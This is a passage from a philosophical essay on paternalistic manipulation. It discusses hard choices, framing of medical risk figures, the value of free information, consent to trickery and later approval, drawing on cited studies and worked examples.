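An influencer can be right about which option is best for someone only if one of the options is best. Raskoff (2022), in *Nudges and hard choices*, argues that for many important decisions, no option is best by the person's own values. She calls a choice hard when someone prefers each option in some respects but has no overall preference between them.

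Raskoff's example is a person deciding whether to become a doctor or a philosopher. Medicine pays better and helps people directly, while philosophy offers more freedom. The person knows this and still has no preference. Raskoff argues that the two careers aren't equally good, because if they were, raising the doctor's salary by 1% would settle the matter, and for many people it wouldn't. The person hasn't yet decided how much money is worth compared with freedom. On Raskoff's view, people resolve such choices by making that decision, and in doing so they partly determine what sort of people they will be. She calls this formative autonomy, and argues that nudging people through a momentous hard choice can deprive them of the chance to exercise it.

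If she is right, it makes no sense to say that the aunt is right 80% of the time about choices like these. The aunt may be sure that her nephew should be a doctor, but his values don't favor either answer, so there is no right answer for her to steer him towards. If he were later satisfied with medicine, that wouldn't show she was right, since he might have been just as glad of his freedom after ten years in philosophy.

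One could object that manipulation must be harmless in such cases, since neither option is worse. It might even help if he has been dithering for a year and is about to lose both places. But then he needs to make a decision, and his aunt can push him to do that without pushing him towards medicine. Raskoff accepts that little is at stake in trivial cases, such as a menu that steers an undecided customer from pancakes to oatmeal.

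Tonya's choice is probably not hard in this sense, because most people's values settle whether to live with a violent partner. The doctor's patient is more likely to face a hard choice, because he may never have decided how much an hour of sleep is worth compared with an hour on the phone to his daughter. The doctor makes that decision for him by threatening him with blindness, and the patient doesn't find out that there was a decision to make.

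### Influencers who know better

The most common reply to Mill is that targets make mistakes too. Lichtenberg mentions self-deception, overconfidence and the effects of framing, and adds that even people who know their own feelings often don't understand their circumstances. The patient knows how tired he is, but he may have little idea what ten more years of inactivity will do to his heart.

This is a good reply to the claim that people always know best, but a more modest version of the argument survives it. A sensible decision requires both the doctor's knowledge of hearts and the patient's knowledge of his evenings. He can combine the two if she tells him the real risks, but not if she tells him he will go blind, because he then weighs his evenings against a danger that barely exists. So when the target's mistake is ignorance, the remedy is usually to inform him, and standard decision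 theory holds that free, accurate information can't be expected to make a rational person's choices worse. The mistakes that favor manipulation are those that remain after people have the facts, above all weakness of will. As the aunt's case shows, manipulation can do better even when there are few of these.

Another reply is that some influencers have excellent track records. An aunt who is right 98% of the time does slightly better by manipulating her nephew than by advising him, even if his willpower is perfect. But she needs some way of knowing she is that good. People who advise openly hear about their errors, because those they advise argue or complain. Manipulated people seldom do, because they don't know they were influenced. The roommate who hides the ex-boyfriend's visit will never find out what her friend would have done, so she could manipulate her friends for years, make many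 mistakes and still think her record was perfect. A good record in giving advice is better evidence, but it may be partly due to people ignoring the advice when it was wrong.

Lichtenberg also argues that claims about the results of paternalism can't justify an absolute ban on it. At most, one could argue that because people can't reliably tell when paternalism will do good, everyone would do better in the long run by following a rule against it. She finds even that unconvincing as a case for a complete ban. Similarly, the objection that influencers are often wrong loses its force against manipulation when an influencer is very unlikely to be wrong and a great deal is at stake.

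This leaves room for exceptions, but people must be able to apply them when they are worried and in a hurry. "Don't manipulate anyone unless you are right" is useless advice, because mistaken manipulators also think they are right. It is better to rely on facts that someone else could check, such as that there is no time to talk, that the person is delirious, or that the influencer is protecting a decision the person has already made. Irving can appeal to the last of these. He can rely on Tonya's own judgment that she should leave her partner, though he could still be wrong to think that her change of heart is temporary. The roommate had a whole evening to ask her friend how she felt about the man. The doctor faced no emergency, and her patient could have answered any question she asked.

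### Hidden self-interest

The discussion so far has assumed that the influencer is honestly mistaken. Sunstein suspects that many supposedly benevolent manipulators are really serving themselves. He infers this from their choice to manipulate. Someone who wants what is best for you and has good arguments would normally give you those arguments. If he doesn't, it may be because they wouldn't hold up if you questioned them.

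This is reasonable evidence but far from proof. People who care about each other also manipulate because they are tired or frightened, or because honest arguments have already failed, as they had with Tonya. The suspicion fits the doctor better, since she doesn't seem to have tried the truth first. Both the doctor and the roommate may be concerned for the other person and also have a second motive they aren't aware of. The doctor may like patients who do as she says, and the roommate may dread having the man around the flat.

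Neither Ambuehl's nor Grossmann's participants had money at stake in what the other person chose, so greed can't explain why they projected their own preferences. Yet some behaved as if they had an interest in getting their way. In Grossmann's second experiment, about 80% of participants gave the other person the information needed to choose well, but those who intervened in the choice were 29.7 percentage points less likely to do so. Participants were also 13.4 points less likely to inform the other person if they believed that an uninformed mistake would lead to the option they themselves favored.

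An influencer with a selfish motive can still be right. A man who hates the smell of smoke may tell his wife to quit smoking for the sake of her lungs, and he will be right that smoking harms them. Since he says it openly, she can allow for his motive, look up the risks and decide how much of his concern is about the smell. If he secretly plays on her fears until she quits, she can't allow for his motive, because she doesn't know it is affecting her.

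## Whether presenting the facts plainly is always better

Anyone tempted to manipulate people for their own good could adopt a simple rule of giving them the facts plainly instead, as the husband does when he openly asks his wife to stop smoking. This means stating the relevant facts, and presenting any advice openly as advice, without choosing words or leaving things out in order to steer people.

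Presenting the facts plainly is a good rule most of the time, but it is much harder to show that it is always better. Perhaps nobody can state facts without steering the listener. Accurate information may also lead some people to make worse choices, and telling people the truth can be condescending.

### How wording changes choices

McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some participants read how many patients would die, and others read how many would survive. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, reproduce the figures:

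| Out of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation therapy |
|---|---|---|
| During treatment | 10 die, 90 survive | 0 die, 100 survive |
| By one year | 32 have died, 68 survive | 23 have died, 77 survive |
| By five years | 66 have died, 34 survive | 78 have died, 22 survive |

Surgery is more dangerous at first, but leaves more people alive after five years. Among participants who read about survivors, 75% chose surgery, compared with 58% of those who read about deaths. The wording swayed physicians as well as patients and students. So a surgeon who thinks an operation is best can get more patients to agree to it by talking about survival, without saying anything false.

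When Macchi and Zulato repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan, the gap was far larger: 81% chose surgery after reading about survivors and 20% after reading about deaths. But several students complained that the numbers didn't add up. They had read the 10, 32 and 66 deaths as separate groups, which makes 108 deaths among 100 patients. The researchers then rewrote the figures as 10 deaths during surgery, "22 more" by one year and "34 more" by five years. With the clearer version, 73% chose surgery after reading about survivors and 71% after reading about deaths.

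Much of this framing effect may therefore be a reading error, which a surgeon could prevent by writing more clearly. But misreading can't explain every framing effect. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011) describes a survey in which researchers in Geneva asked doctors and recently hospitalised patients to compare a new drug with an old one. The figures were too simple to add up wrongly, but how they were described still greatly changed how many people rated the new drug as more effective.

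| Description of the new drug | Doctors | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| 96% survive, compared with 94% on the old drug | 52% | 52% |
| 4% die, compared with 6% on the old drug | 68% | 67% |
| It reduces deaths by a third | 94% | 89% |
| All three descriptions | 70% | 71% |

The researchers had expected the doctors to do better than the patients, but the doctors didn't. A doctor may therefore pass on a slanted impression without knowing it, by repeating the figure that impressed her.

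### Giving both descriptions

Giving people both the survival and the death figures doesn't reliably produce a result halfway between the effects of giving each alone. In Geneva, people who saw all three descriptions responded much like those who saw only deaths. Mazur and Hickam (1990), in *Treatment Preferences of Patients and Physicians*, found the same among patients given both kinds of figures for three points in time. But when given figures for six points, patients and physicians chose as people usually do after reading about survival.

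Peng, He and colleagues (2013), in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, gave Chinese medical students a similar choice between surgery and radiation. Students who read both survival and death figures chose much like those who read only survival figures. The wording affected the advice students gave a patient but made no significant difference to what they chose for themselves. O'Connor, Boyd and colleagues (1985), in *Eliciting Preferences for Alternative Cancer Drug Treatments*, traced the effect of wording in their study mainly to whether the word "survive" appeared at all.

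So giving both figures doesn't guarantee neutrality, but it saves the patient from having to work out one from the other. The doctor also can't easily predict which way the combination will push him, so she can hardly be using it to steer him. The choices people make when they see all the figures also provide a rough standard for judging shorter descriptions. By that standard, a Geneva doctor with time for only one comparison should have given the death rates and avoided saying "reduces deaths by a third". The standard is only rough because, as Mazur and Hickam found, even the amount of data can change what people choose.

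### Leaving facts out

Doctors also decide which facts to mention. In *Influence of selective phrasing on consent to DNAR*, Inarimori and Maeda (2026) studied this with do-not-resuscitate orders, which tell staff not to try to revive a patient whose heart or breathing stops. They asked people in Japan to imagine that their elderly mother was in a coma and unlikely to improve. The doctor also told some participants that resuscitation might prolong her life slightly, and told others that it might make her suffer more. Of those who heard about prolonging life, 53% agreed to the order, compared with 79% of those who heard about suffering.

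Both statements could be true, but they are different facts, so a doctor who mentions only one leaves the family less informed. In a second experiment, the doctor mentioned both. The order then made no significant difference, with 76% agreeing when suffering came last and 73% when it came first. A doctor can say both sentences in ten seconds, so presenting the facts plainly isn't difficult here.

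These participants agreed nearly as often as those who had heard only about suffering. This suggests that mentioning only the chance of a slightly longer life distorts the decision more, though the comparison is across separate experiments and the participants were only imagining a dying parent. Inarimori and Maeda also conclude that calling the order "natural" care, a common expression in Japan, makes people more likely to agree. Their evidence is weak, because both groups in that experiment read the expression and did not differ significantly.

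### Whether steering is unavoidable

A surgeon who gives both the survival rate and the death rate still has to give one first, and a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. Some defenders of nudges conclude that since people can't avoid steering each other, doing so deliberately isn't manipulative.

Lichtenberg supports the claim that steering is unavoidable with a story from the legal scholar William Simon. Simon defended Mrs. Jones, a housekeeper accused of leaving the scene of a minor traffic accident. She hoped he would tell her whether to accept a plea deal, but he insisted that the decision was hers. He explained the deal's advantages, then its disadvantages, and finished by saying that it probably wouldn't have bad practical consequences, "but it wouldn't be total justice". She was ready to refuse. A more experienced colleague then went over the same considerations in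 the opposite order, said slightly more about the remote possibility of jail, and left out the remark about justice. She accepted the deal.

Lichtenberg concludes that it is naive to expect people to provide information without nudging. The story shows that Simon influenced Mrs. Jones while trying hard not to. But it also supports giving advice openly. She had asked him what to do, and if he had told her what he thought and why, she could have questioned his reasons, which she couldn't do with the order of his list.

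In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle answers the argument from unavoidability with an example. A man is travelling to a job interview on a subway train so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He notices a rival for the job standing by the door, and bumps him out of the train just as the door closes. Some bumping was unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse what he did. Similarly, people constantly influence each other in non-rational ways, but that doesn't by itself entitle anyone to do it on purpose.

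This reply is good but incomplete, because the man on the train could have kept still, whereas the surgeon has to use some words. Once she knows how the survival figure affects people, she can no longer choose it innocently. She is more like a passenger who loses his footing when the train lurches and sees that he will fall on somebody. He may aim for the man in the thick coat. He chose whom to bump only because he had to bump someone, and the other passengers could accept his reason.

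The surgeon likewise needs an acceptable reason for her wording. She might choose the figures that patients misread least, or those that lead to the decisions people make when they have all the facts. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, whom Lichtenberg quotes, object to intentional shaping of people's choices because it "imposes the will of one agent on another". Lichtenberg replies that without it, people are still influenced by however their options happen to be arranged. Both points seem right, and they are compatible. The surgeon should consider the effects of her wording, but she should not choose it to get the answer she wants.

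Plain presentation is possible even if perfectly neutral presentation isn't, because whether a presentation is plain depends on the speaker's reasons for choosing it. People are good at finding respectable reasons for what they already want to do, so the surgeon could test hers by asking whether she would still use the survival figure if it made patients refuse the operation.

Deciding how much a speaker must include is harder. Lichtenberg describes an experiment in which researchers showed people in remote Ethiopian villages documentaries about others from the region who had escaped poverty through hard work and careful choices. Six months later, saving and children's schooling had improved slightly. Films about people who had worked hard and stayed poor would have been equally true, and she finds it peculiar to demand that the researchers show those too. She may be right, but the researchers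 could have said that not everyone who tries this succeeds. That would have given the villagers a fairer idea of their chances without spoiling the films.

### The value of free information

A mathematical argument supports giving people the facts. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational person can't expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. Torsell (2024) explains the proof and its history in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Frank Ramsey had reached a similar result in a note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

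Suppose a drug will do a patient either 10 units of good or 6 units of harm, with equal chance, depending on his genes. Refusing it is worth 0. If he knows nothing about his genes, he should take it, because its average value is 2. A free genetic test would let him take the drug only if it helps. He would then get 10 half the time and 0 half the time, which raises the average to 5.

For the general case, let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the value of option *j* if the test gives result *k*, multiplied by the probability of that result. A person who decides without the test must choose one option for all results, so the best she can do is the largest total that any single option offers. A person who decides after the test can choose the best option for each result. Good's proof relies on the fact that

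Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*).

The left side is the value of deciding after seeing the test result, and the right side is the value of deciding without it. The left side is at least as large, because someone who has seen the result can still do whatever she would have done without it. They are equal only if some option is best whatever the result.

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved the related result that a rational person never does worse on average with an exact report than with a blurred version of it, whatever her goals are. "The harm is more than 5" is a blurred version of "the harm is 10", since anyone who knows the exact figure can work out the vaguer statement. This result seems to favor plain presentation very strongly, because it covers true statements that leave out detail as well as lies.

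But the results hold only under certain conditions. Getting the information must involve no expense, time, worry or other burden, and must not itself change the outcome, as it can when telling patients about a side effect helps cause it. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" without such qualifications. The person must also understand the information and then do what is best in light of it. A clearer statement can correct a misunderstanding, like that of the students who counted 108 deaths among 100 patients, but weakness of will is harder to remedy.

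### A dessert that does harm later

Suppose a man is about to eat a dessert that will give him 6 units of pleasure now and, depending on the ingredients, 4, 10 or 25 units of harm later, with equal chance. He would be better off eating it only if the harm is 4. But he has present bias, meaning that at the table he counts later harm at only half its real size. His sister made the dessert and knows how harmful it is.

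If she tells him the exact figure, he will treat a harm of 4 as 2, a harm of 10 as 5, and a harm of 25 as 12.5. He will eat the dessert in the first two cases because the pleasure of 6 seems larger than the harm. This is a mistake when the harm is 10.

Now suppose she tells him only whether the harm is more than 5. If it isn't, he knows it is 4 and eats the dessert. If it is, he can't tell whether it is 10 or 25. Their average is 17.5, which he counts as 8.75, so he skips the dessert. He now makes the right choice in every case.

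If she tells him nothing, he will expect a harm of 13, count it as 6.5 and refuse. The table shows his average outcome when the later harm is counted in full.

| What his sister tells him | When he eats the dessert | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| The exact harm | When the harm is 4 or 10 | −0.67 |
| Nothing | Never | 0 |
| Whether the harm is more than 5 | When the harm is 4 | +0.67 |

Telling the person the exact figure gives the worst result, worse even than saying nothing. This doesn't contradict Good or Blackwell, whose results apply to whatever the person is trying to maximise when he chooses. By the values he has at the table, the exact figure is best for him, averaging 1.67 against 1.33 for the vaguer warning, but he will not have those values tomorrow.

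In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, the economists Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) consider someone who can find out, without effort or expense, how much a pleasure will harm her later, but who can't commit in advance to what she will do. They show that she may sensibly stop learning before she knows everything, and that when she does, she is better off at every stage of her life than if she had learned it all.

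People also avoid information for worse reasons. In an experiment in *Strategic self-ignorance*, 58% of participants ignored free information about the calories in a meal, and as a result those at risk ate significantly more. The man with the dessert benefits from not knowing because he assumes the worst, but someone who assumes the best can use ignorance as an excuse.

Mariotti, Schweizer and colleagues (2023), in *Information nudges and self-control*, find that the message that serves people with present bias best has the same form as the sister's warning, advising them to abstain whenever the risk is above some cutoff. But the cutoff has to suit the person. If the man counted later harm at 30% instead of half, he would count the average harm of 17.5 as 5.25, ignore the warning and eat the dessert even when the harm was 25. His average result would be −7, compared with −0.67 if he had the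 exact figures. To make him abstain, his sister would have to save her warning for the most harmful dessert, so he would get no warning about a harm of 10, although he would have been glad of one. Mariotti and colleagues find that some people may have to go without a warning in this way.

In this example, the sister's vague warning is an improvement only if he counts later harm at between about 34% and 60% of its real size. Above that range, he would choose correctly with the exact figures. Just below it, the warning makes things much worse. So she needs to know both how harmful the dessert is and how weak his will is, and people often misjudge those close to them. She also has to want what he wants. If she cared only about his health, she would do best to say nothing so that he never ate the dessert, and he would miss a pleasure worth having.

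### Whether a vague truth is manipulative

The sister's warning is true, but she leaves out the exact figure because of what her brother would do with it. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) discusses a similar case, in which Anna is defending her views on abortion to Bob. She deliberately leaves out some true facts about fetal development because she thinks they would mislead him. Breakey calls this rational manipulation, because Anna offers Bob good reasons while secretly controlling which reasons he hears. He thinks it usually wrongs the listener.

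One of Breakey's conditions is that the other person has no compelling reason to expect the omission. If the man believes his sister is telling him everything she knows, she is manipulating him much as Anna manipulates Bob. But if he knows that she only ever says whether the harm is above 5, he isn't misled. The warning still works just as well, since his calculation depended on knowing what "more than 5" left open. The doctor's threat of blindness, by contrast, would stop working as soon as her patient understood what she was doing.

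However, when the dessert is in front of him, he will want the exact figure and may ask for it. If his sister refuses, she is overriding what he wants at that moment, even if he agreed to the arrangement yesterday. She isn't deceiving him, but he may have a complaint about paternalism.

She could avoid the problem by telling him everything a day earlier. The pleasure and the harm are then both in the future, so he discounts them equally and sees that the pleasure isn't worth a harm of 10. If he can commit himself, perhaps by asking her not to serve him any, he gets the same average result of 0.67 while knowing all the facts. Carrillo and Mariotti's argument for ignorance applies only to people who can't commit in advance. Many people can, at least some of the time, and for them the timing of the facts may matter more than the amount.

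Omitting facts is harder to defend when the aim is to prevent a misunderstanding. Inarimori and Maeda suggest that if families tend to overestimate the small chance that resuscitation will succeed, as they may after watching medical dramas, a doctor might leave it out. By Breakey's account, this is rational manipulation unless the family expects the omission. The doctor could better correct an exaggerated hope by saying that resuscitation rarely works in such cases. If the family still misunderstands, they will ask about it, so the doctor can at least find out.

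### Whether giving reasons is always respectful

Giving someone all the relevant facts, clearly and at the right time, can still be disrespectful. Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that offering people reasons can be paternalistic when it comes from distrust of their ability to manage their own lives, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on something that is theirs to deal with.

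Suppose the silent roommate had told her friend about the ex-boyfriend's visit, then listed six true reasons not to call him, all of which her friend already knew. The friend might reasonably answer that she has known the man for four years and would like a minute to think. The roommate hasn't deceived her or slanted the facts, but she has treated her as someone who can't be trusted to think about the news on her own.

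Under Tsai's conditions, this objection doesn't apply to all advice. A pharmacist who warns a customer not to take two drugs together doesn't convey distrust of the customer's judgement, because the customer had no way of knowing about the danger.

Davis (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees with Tsai that giving someone reasons can be wrong, but disagrees about why. Davis thinks the central problem is that the person doesn't want them. The two views differ on a friend who admires your judgement but keeps sending you articles about your diet after you have asked him to stop. He doesn't distrust you, so Tsai's explanation doesn't apply, but Davis can say that he is acting against your will. They also differ on a man who asks his daughter for financial advice, not knowing that she thinks he is a fool. Davis has less to object to because the man wants the advice,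 but many people would still find something disrespectful in how she gives it if her opinion of him shows. Unwelcome persuasion and condescending persuasion may be two different faults.

Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, replies that Tsai's central case isn't an example of ideal rational persuasion. One could say the same about the roommate. Ideally, people who reason with each other also listen, and she gave her friend no chance to answer. This reply preserves the claim that rational persuasion is respectful by requiring more of it than true premises and good arguments. But then someone trying to influence another person can't show that she was respectful merely by pointing out that everything she said was true and relevant.

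Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, identifies a further difficulty with trying to change beliefs that people hold partly for personal reasons, such as loyalty to family and friends. A persuader who ignores those reasons is insensitive. One who mentions them is uncivil, because doing so suggests that the other person didn't reach the belief by thinking. One who quietly works around them, perhaps by finding a speaker from the right social group, is manipulative. Marshall is writing mainly about politics and thinks persuasion is often justified anyway, but the same problem arises when someone tries to talk a relative out of a miracle diet that all her friends are on.

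These objections to lecturing don't make manipulation any better. The roommate who hides the visit distrusts her friend at least as much as the one who lists six reasons, and gives her no chance to object. Her friend avoids feeling patronized only because she doesn't know what was done. If the lecture is disrespectful, the respectful alternative is to tell her about the visit without listing the reasons.

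### Nudges that give reasons

Nudging people may also differ less from giving them reasons than it seems to. The philosopher Neil Levy argued in 2019 that nudging often is giving reasons. When an employer enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out, employees may take this as a sign that the employer recommends the plan. The recommendation is some evidence that joining is sensible, so someone who joins because of it has responded to a reason, even if he never puts it into words.

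The choice of wording can also be evidence. In 2003 Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson found that people tended to call a cup half full if it had been empty before, and half empty if it had been full. Listeners correctly inferred the cup's history from the description. The researchers found that speakers chose between survival and mortality figures in a similar way. So a patient who is encouraged when a surgeon says that 90% survive may be correctly inferring that the surgeon thinks this is a good result.

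If Levy is right, some nudges are more respectful than their critics suppose. But if nudges can give reasons, they can also give false ones. A surgeon who thinks 90% is a poor survival rate, and mentions survivors only to get a signature, misleads her patient. Road lines that make drivers think they are going faster than they are provide no evidence about speed. Levy's argument therefore defends only nudgers whose hints are sincere, and they could usually make the same recommendation openly. A patient is more likely to ask a surgeon why she recommends an operation than why she mentioned the survivors.

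### Nudges that people know about

Someone who uses a nudge could combine it with plain presentation by telling people about it. Experiments so far suggest that this often doesn't ruin the effect, though many people expect it to. In 2015 George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating what medical care someone wants if they become too ill to say. The form had a treatment option already selected. The researchers told participants about this, either before they began or afterwards with a chance to change their answers, and the preselected option still influenced what they chose.

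In a study reported in 2016, Floor Kroese and colleagues moved healthy snacks next to the till in Dutch railway-station shops. In one version, they also put up a sign explaining that they had done so to help people make healthier choices. Sales of the healthy snacks rose with or without the sign. Sales of unhealthy snacks didn't fall, so some customers may have bought more food.

Disclosure may still weaken some nudges despite these results. Small studies can miss modest effects, and customers hurrying for a train may not have read the sign. One would also expect these particular nudges to survive disclosure. People may keep a preselected option because they take it as a recommendation or don't want to think about it, and both reasons remain after someone points it out. A lie about going blind leaves people no such reason to go along with it once they know it is false. But if a nudge works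 just as well when people know about it, the person using it can't give the usual excuse for secrecy, that disclosure would make the nudge less effective.

### Teaching people to decide

In 2017, Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff described another alternative, which they call boosts. Unlike a nudge, a boost teaches people a skill they can choose whether to use in later decisions.

The best-known example concerns medical tests. Suppose 1% of women who have a mammogram have breast cancer, and the test detects 90% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy women. Most people, including many doctors, greatly overestimate the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. The chance is much easier to work out if they imagine 1,000 women. Ten have cancer, and nine of these test positive. About 89 of the 990 healthy women also test positive. So only nine of the about 98 women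 with positive results, or roughly one in eleven, have cancer. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues reported in 2007 that 21% of a group of 160 gynaecologists chose the best answer to a question like this before learning the method, and 87% did afterwards.

Boosts of this kind address misunderstanding, not weakness of will. The patient who knows he should exercise doesn't need help with percentages, but he can learn skills for acting on what he knows. In 2006 Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 94 tests of "if-then" plans, such as deciding to go for a walk as soon as dinner is over, and found that on average the plans had a medium-to-large effect on whether people reached their goals. The doctor could have taught her patient to make such a plan at the same appointment where she told him he would go blind.

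Training requires time and a willing learner, and it works best before a crisis. If Irving had helped Tonya, in the week she left, to decide exactly whom she would call when she felt like going back, he might not have needed to frighten her later, when a taxi was waiting and it was too late to teach her anything.

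## Consent, later approval and openness as tests

In the week she left, besides asking Irving for a plan of whom to call, Tonya could have told him to say whatever it took to stop her if she ever started packing to go back. If he had later frightened her to stop her, he would have been doing what she asked.

Manipulating someone might be acceptable if she agreed to it in advance, if she would have agreed, if she will approve later, if the influencer could admit to it openly, or if nothing honest would have worked. None of these conditions is a complete test, but some are better than others.

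### Asking to be tricked

Ruth is giving up smoking and asks her friend Sam to use any trick he likes to keep her from starting again. At a party the next week, she asks him for the cigarettes he has been keeping for her. They are in his coat, but he says he left them at home. She grumbles, goes without, and is pleased about it in the morning.

Sam's lie doesn't seem paternalistic. Dworkin defines paternalism as interference without consent, and Cholbi also holds that consent removes the paternalism. Similarly, Sunstein thinks in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that when people would rather not choose at all, we should be inclined to respect that preference, "not because we are paternalistic but because we are not paternalistic".

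Sam manipulates Ruth, because he deceives her and she acts on what he says. But her consent seems to cancel the objection to his trick, much as joining a football match cancels any objection to an opponent's feint. If the trick were pro tanto wrong even here, it would have been better for Sam to refuse openly. Ruth would disagree, because she asked for tricks knowing that she would argue with a refusal and then walk to the shop.

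Consent to "any trick" can't cover everything, though. Suppose Sam gets Ruth out of the party by telling her that her father has had a stroke. She wasn't thinking of that trick when she agreed, and she could rightly be furious. She could agree only to particular tricks, but then they would stop working. If she has approved the lie that Sam left the cigarettes at home, she will look in his coat. The best she can do is set limits without specifying the exact trick, for example by letting Sam lie about where the cigarettes are but never about her family.

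Suppose that at the party Ruth says the deal is off and she wants a cigarette. People can normally withdraw consent whenever they like. A patient who agreed to an operation last week may refuse it on the way to the operating theatre. But Ruth made the arrangement for evenings like this one. Homer's Odysseus ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and to tighten the ropes if he begged them to let him go, and few readers think the sailors wronged him by obeying his original order.

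Whether Sam may carry on depends largely on whether Ruth foresaw this. If she told him to ignore anything she said at parties, her change of mind is what she predicted, so it is poor evidence that she has reconsidered. If she phones him on Tuesday morning and says she has thought it over and would rather smoke, he should give the cigarettes back. They could agree in advance that she can cancel the arrangement at any time with a day's notice. She could still end it whenever she chose, but a single craving will usually have passed before the day is up.

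Consent to trickery is harder to withdraw than consent to physical restraint. Odysseus could feel the ropes and knew what he was asking the sailors to undo. If Sam lies well, Ruth doesn't know that he is tricking her, and she may never think to tell him to stop. He ought to ask her now and then, when she is calm, whether she still wants his help.

### What the person would have agreed to

Most people who are manipulated never agreed to it. The manipulator can still argue that they would have agreed had they been calm and known the facts. This argument is often reasonable. Paramedics, for example, treat an unconscious stranger because they assume he would want them to. Irving can similarly say that Tonya, when she was calm and left, would have wanted him to frighten her now that she is lonely and packing.

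The danger is that influencers will imagine a target who agrees with them. Sunstein's *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020) proposes that regulators presume in favor of respecting people's choices about their own lives, but only if those choices are "adequately informed and sufficiently free from behavioral biases". Somebody has to decide what counts as adequate and sufficient. The doctor might reasonably begin by imagining that her patient knows the real risks of inactivity. Next she imagines him without his laziness, and then without caring more about tonight than about his old age. By now his late phone calls with his daughter look like more short-sightedness, so she leaves those out too. The imagined patient agrees with everything she says because she has given him her own priorities.

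She could limit herself to removing influences the patient himself regards as distortions. Ruth regards her cravings that way, but the patient doesn't think love for his daughter distorts anything. But this rule is too strict for people who don't recognise their own distortions. Kiener (2021), in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, discusses a woman he calls Betty, whose story comes partly from real clinical practice. She has early cervical cancer, which surgery would almost certainly cure, and she refuses the surgery because she feels well and is prejudiced against her doctor, who is black. Kiener adds the invented detail that Betty trusts white men from her own religious community almost without limit. Her doctor asks a nurse who is one of these men to tell her to take the evidence seriously and make up her own mind. Betty looks at the evidence, realises how stubborn she has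 been, and agrees to the operation.

Whether Betty would have consented to this scheme if she had been informed and calm depends on whether we imagine her with her prejudice. If she still had it, she would probably resent the scheme, but without it she would presumably want someone to save her prejudiced self by any harmless trick that worked. To get the second answer, we have to take away a belief that she holds firmly and doesn't regard as a mistake. We are right to take it away, but in doing so we rely on our own view of what is reasonable, not hers.

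*Banishing the Inner Econ and Justifying Paternalistic Nudges* criticises Thaler and Sunstein for judging choices by people's "purified" preferences, arguing that people have no stable ranking of their options and construct their preferences when they have to choose. If so, there may be no fact about what the calm patient wants until someone asks him, and his answer may depend on how they ask.

Someone can also agree to a goal without agreeing to be tricked into it. The imagined patient, being informed, knows that he is very unlikely to go blind. He may well accept that he should exercise and still wonder why his doctor doesn't just say so. Some people would welcome the trick, as Ruth did, but the doctor needs evidence that her patient is one of them, such as something he has said or done before.

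### Later approval

In a 1972 paper, Dworkin described parents' paternalism as a wager that the child will eventually see the wisdom of the restrictions. Rosemary Carter argued in 1977 that consent can justify paternalism even when it is given afterwards. This fits much of ordinary experience. For example, a man whose wife nagged him into seeing a doctor about a mole may be grateful to her for years.

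But manipulation can produce the gratitude that is supposed to justify it. If Tonya thanks Irving because she still believes that her ex-partner has bought a gun, her thanks show only that the lie worked. A cult could even brainwash someone into being grateful for the brainwashing.

Anyone who relies on later approval therefore has to discount approval of this kind, but not all approval that results from manipulation. The student whose teacher manipulated her into taking a class approves because of what she learned there. She wouldn't have learned it without the manipulation, but that is no reason to dismiss her approval, because unlike Tonya's gratitude, it doesn't depend on a false belief. A better test would be whether people still approve once they know what the influencer did. If the doctor told her patient a year later that he had never been likely to go blind, he might not mind, or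 he might be upset enough to find another doctor.

People can also be glad of the result and still condemn the method. In 1973 a gas explosion in Texas burned Dax Cowart so badly that he lost his sight and the use of his hands. He repeatedly asked his doctors to let him die, but they treated him against his will for about a year. He later became a lawyer and said he was happy to be alive, but he still insisted that the doctors had been wrong to overrule him. They used force, not manipulation, but Tonya could likewise be thankful that she stayed away and angry about the story of the gun.

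Besides, Irving has to predict whether she will approve before he acts, and someone who is about to frighten a friend will want to believe that she will thank him.

### How people react to lies told for their own good

*A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying* (Lupoli, 2018) reports seven experiments that Lupoli ran with Emma Levine and Adam Greenberg, with 2,260 participants in all. Five of them used a game in which a "sender", really a computer, told the participant whether a coin had landed on heads or tails. In the basic version, the participant then guessed heads or tails, and the guess determined which of two prizes they might win. Only the sender knew what the prizes were. Afterwards, the participant learned about the prizes and whether the sender had lied.

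In the first experiment, with 192 participants, some lies steered people from one gamble to another, such as from a 50% chance of $1 to a 25% chance of $2.25. Neither gamble is clearly better, so the sender had to guess which one the participant would want. Lupoli and his colleagues call these lies paternalistic. Other lies got the participant a second ticket for the same lottery. Participants rated the sender's moral character from 1 to 7.

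| Effect of lying | Sender told the truth | Sender lied |
|---|---|---|
| A different gamble, not clearly better | 4.94 | 3.62 |
| A second ticket for the same lottery | 3.99 | 4.54 |

People were at least as happy with a lie that plainly benefited them as with the truth, but they thought much worse of a sender who had lied on a guess about what would benefit them. In a later experiment, participants who had been told a paternalistic lie doubted the sender's good intentions and felt that the sender had violated their autonomy and misjudged what they wanted.

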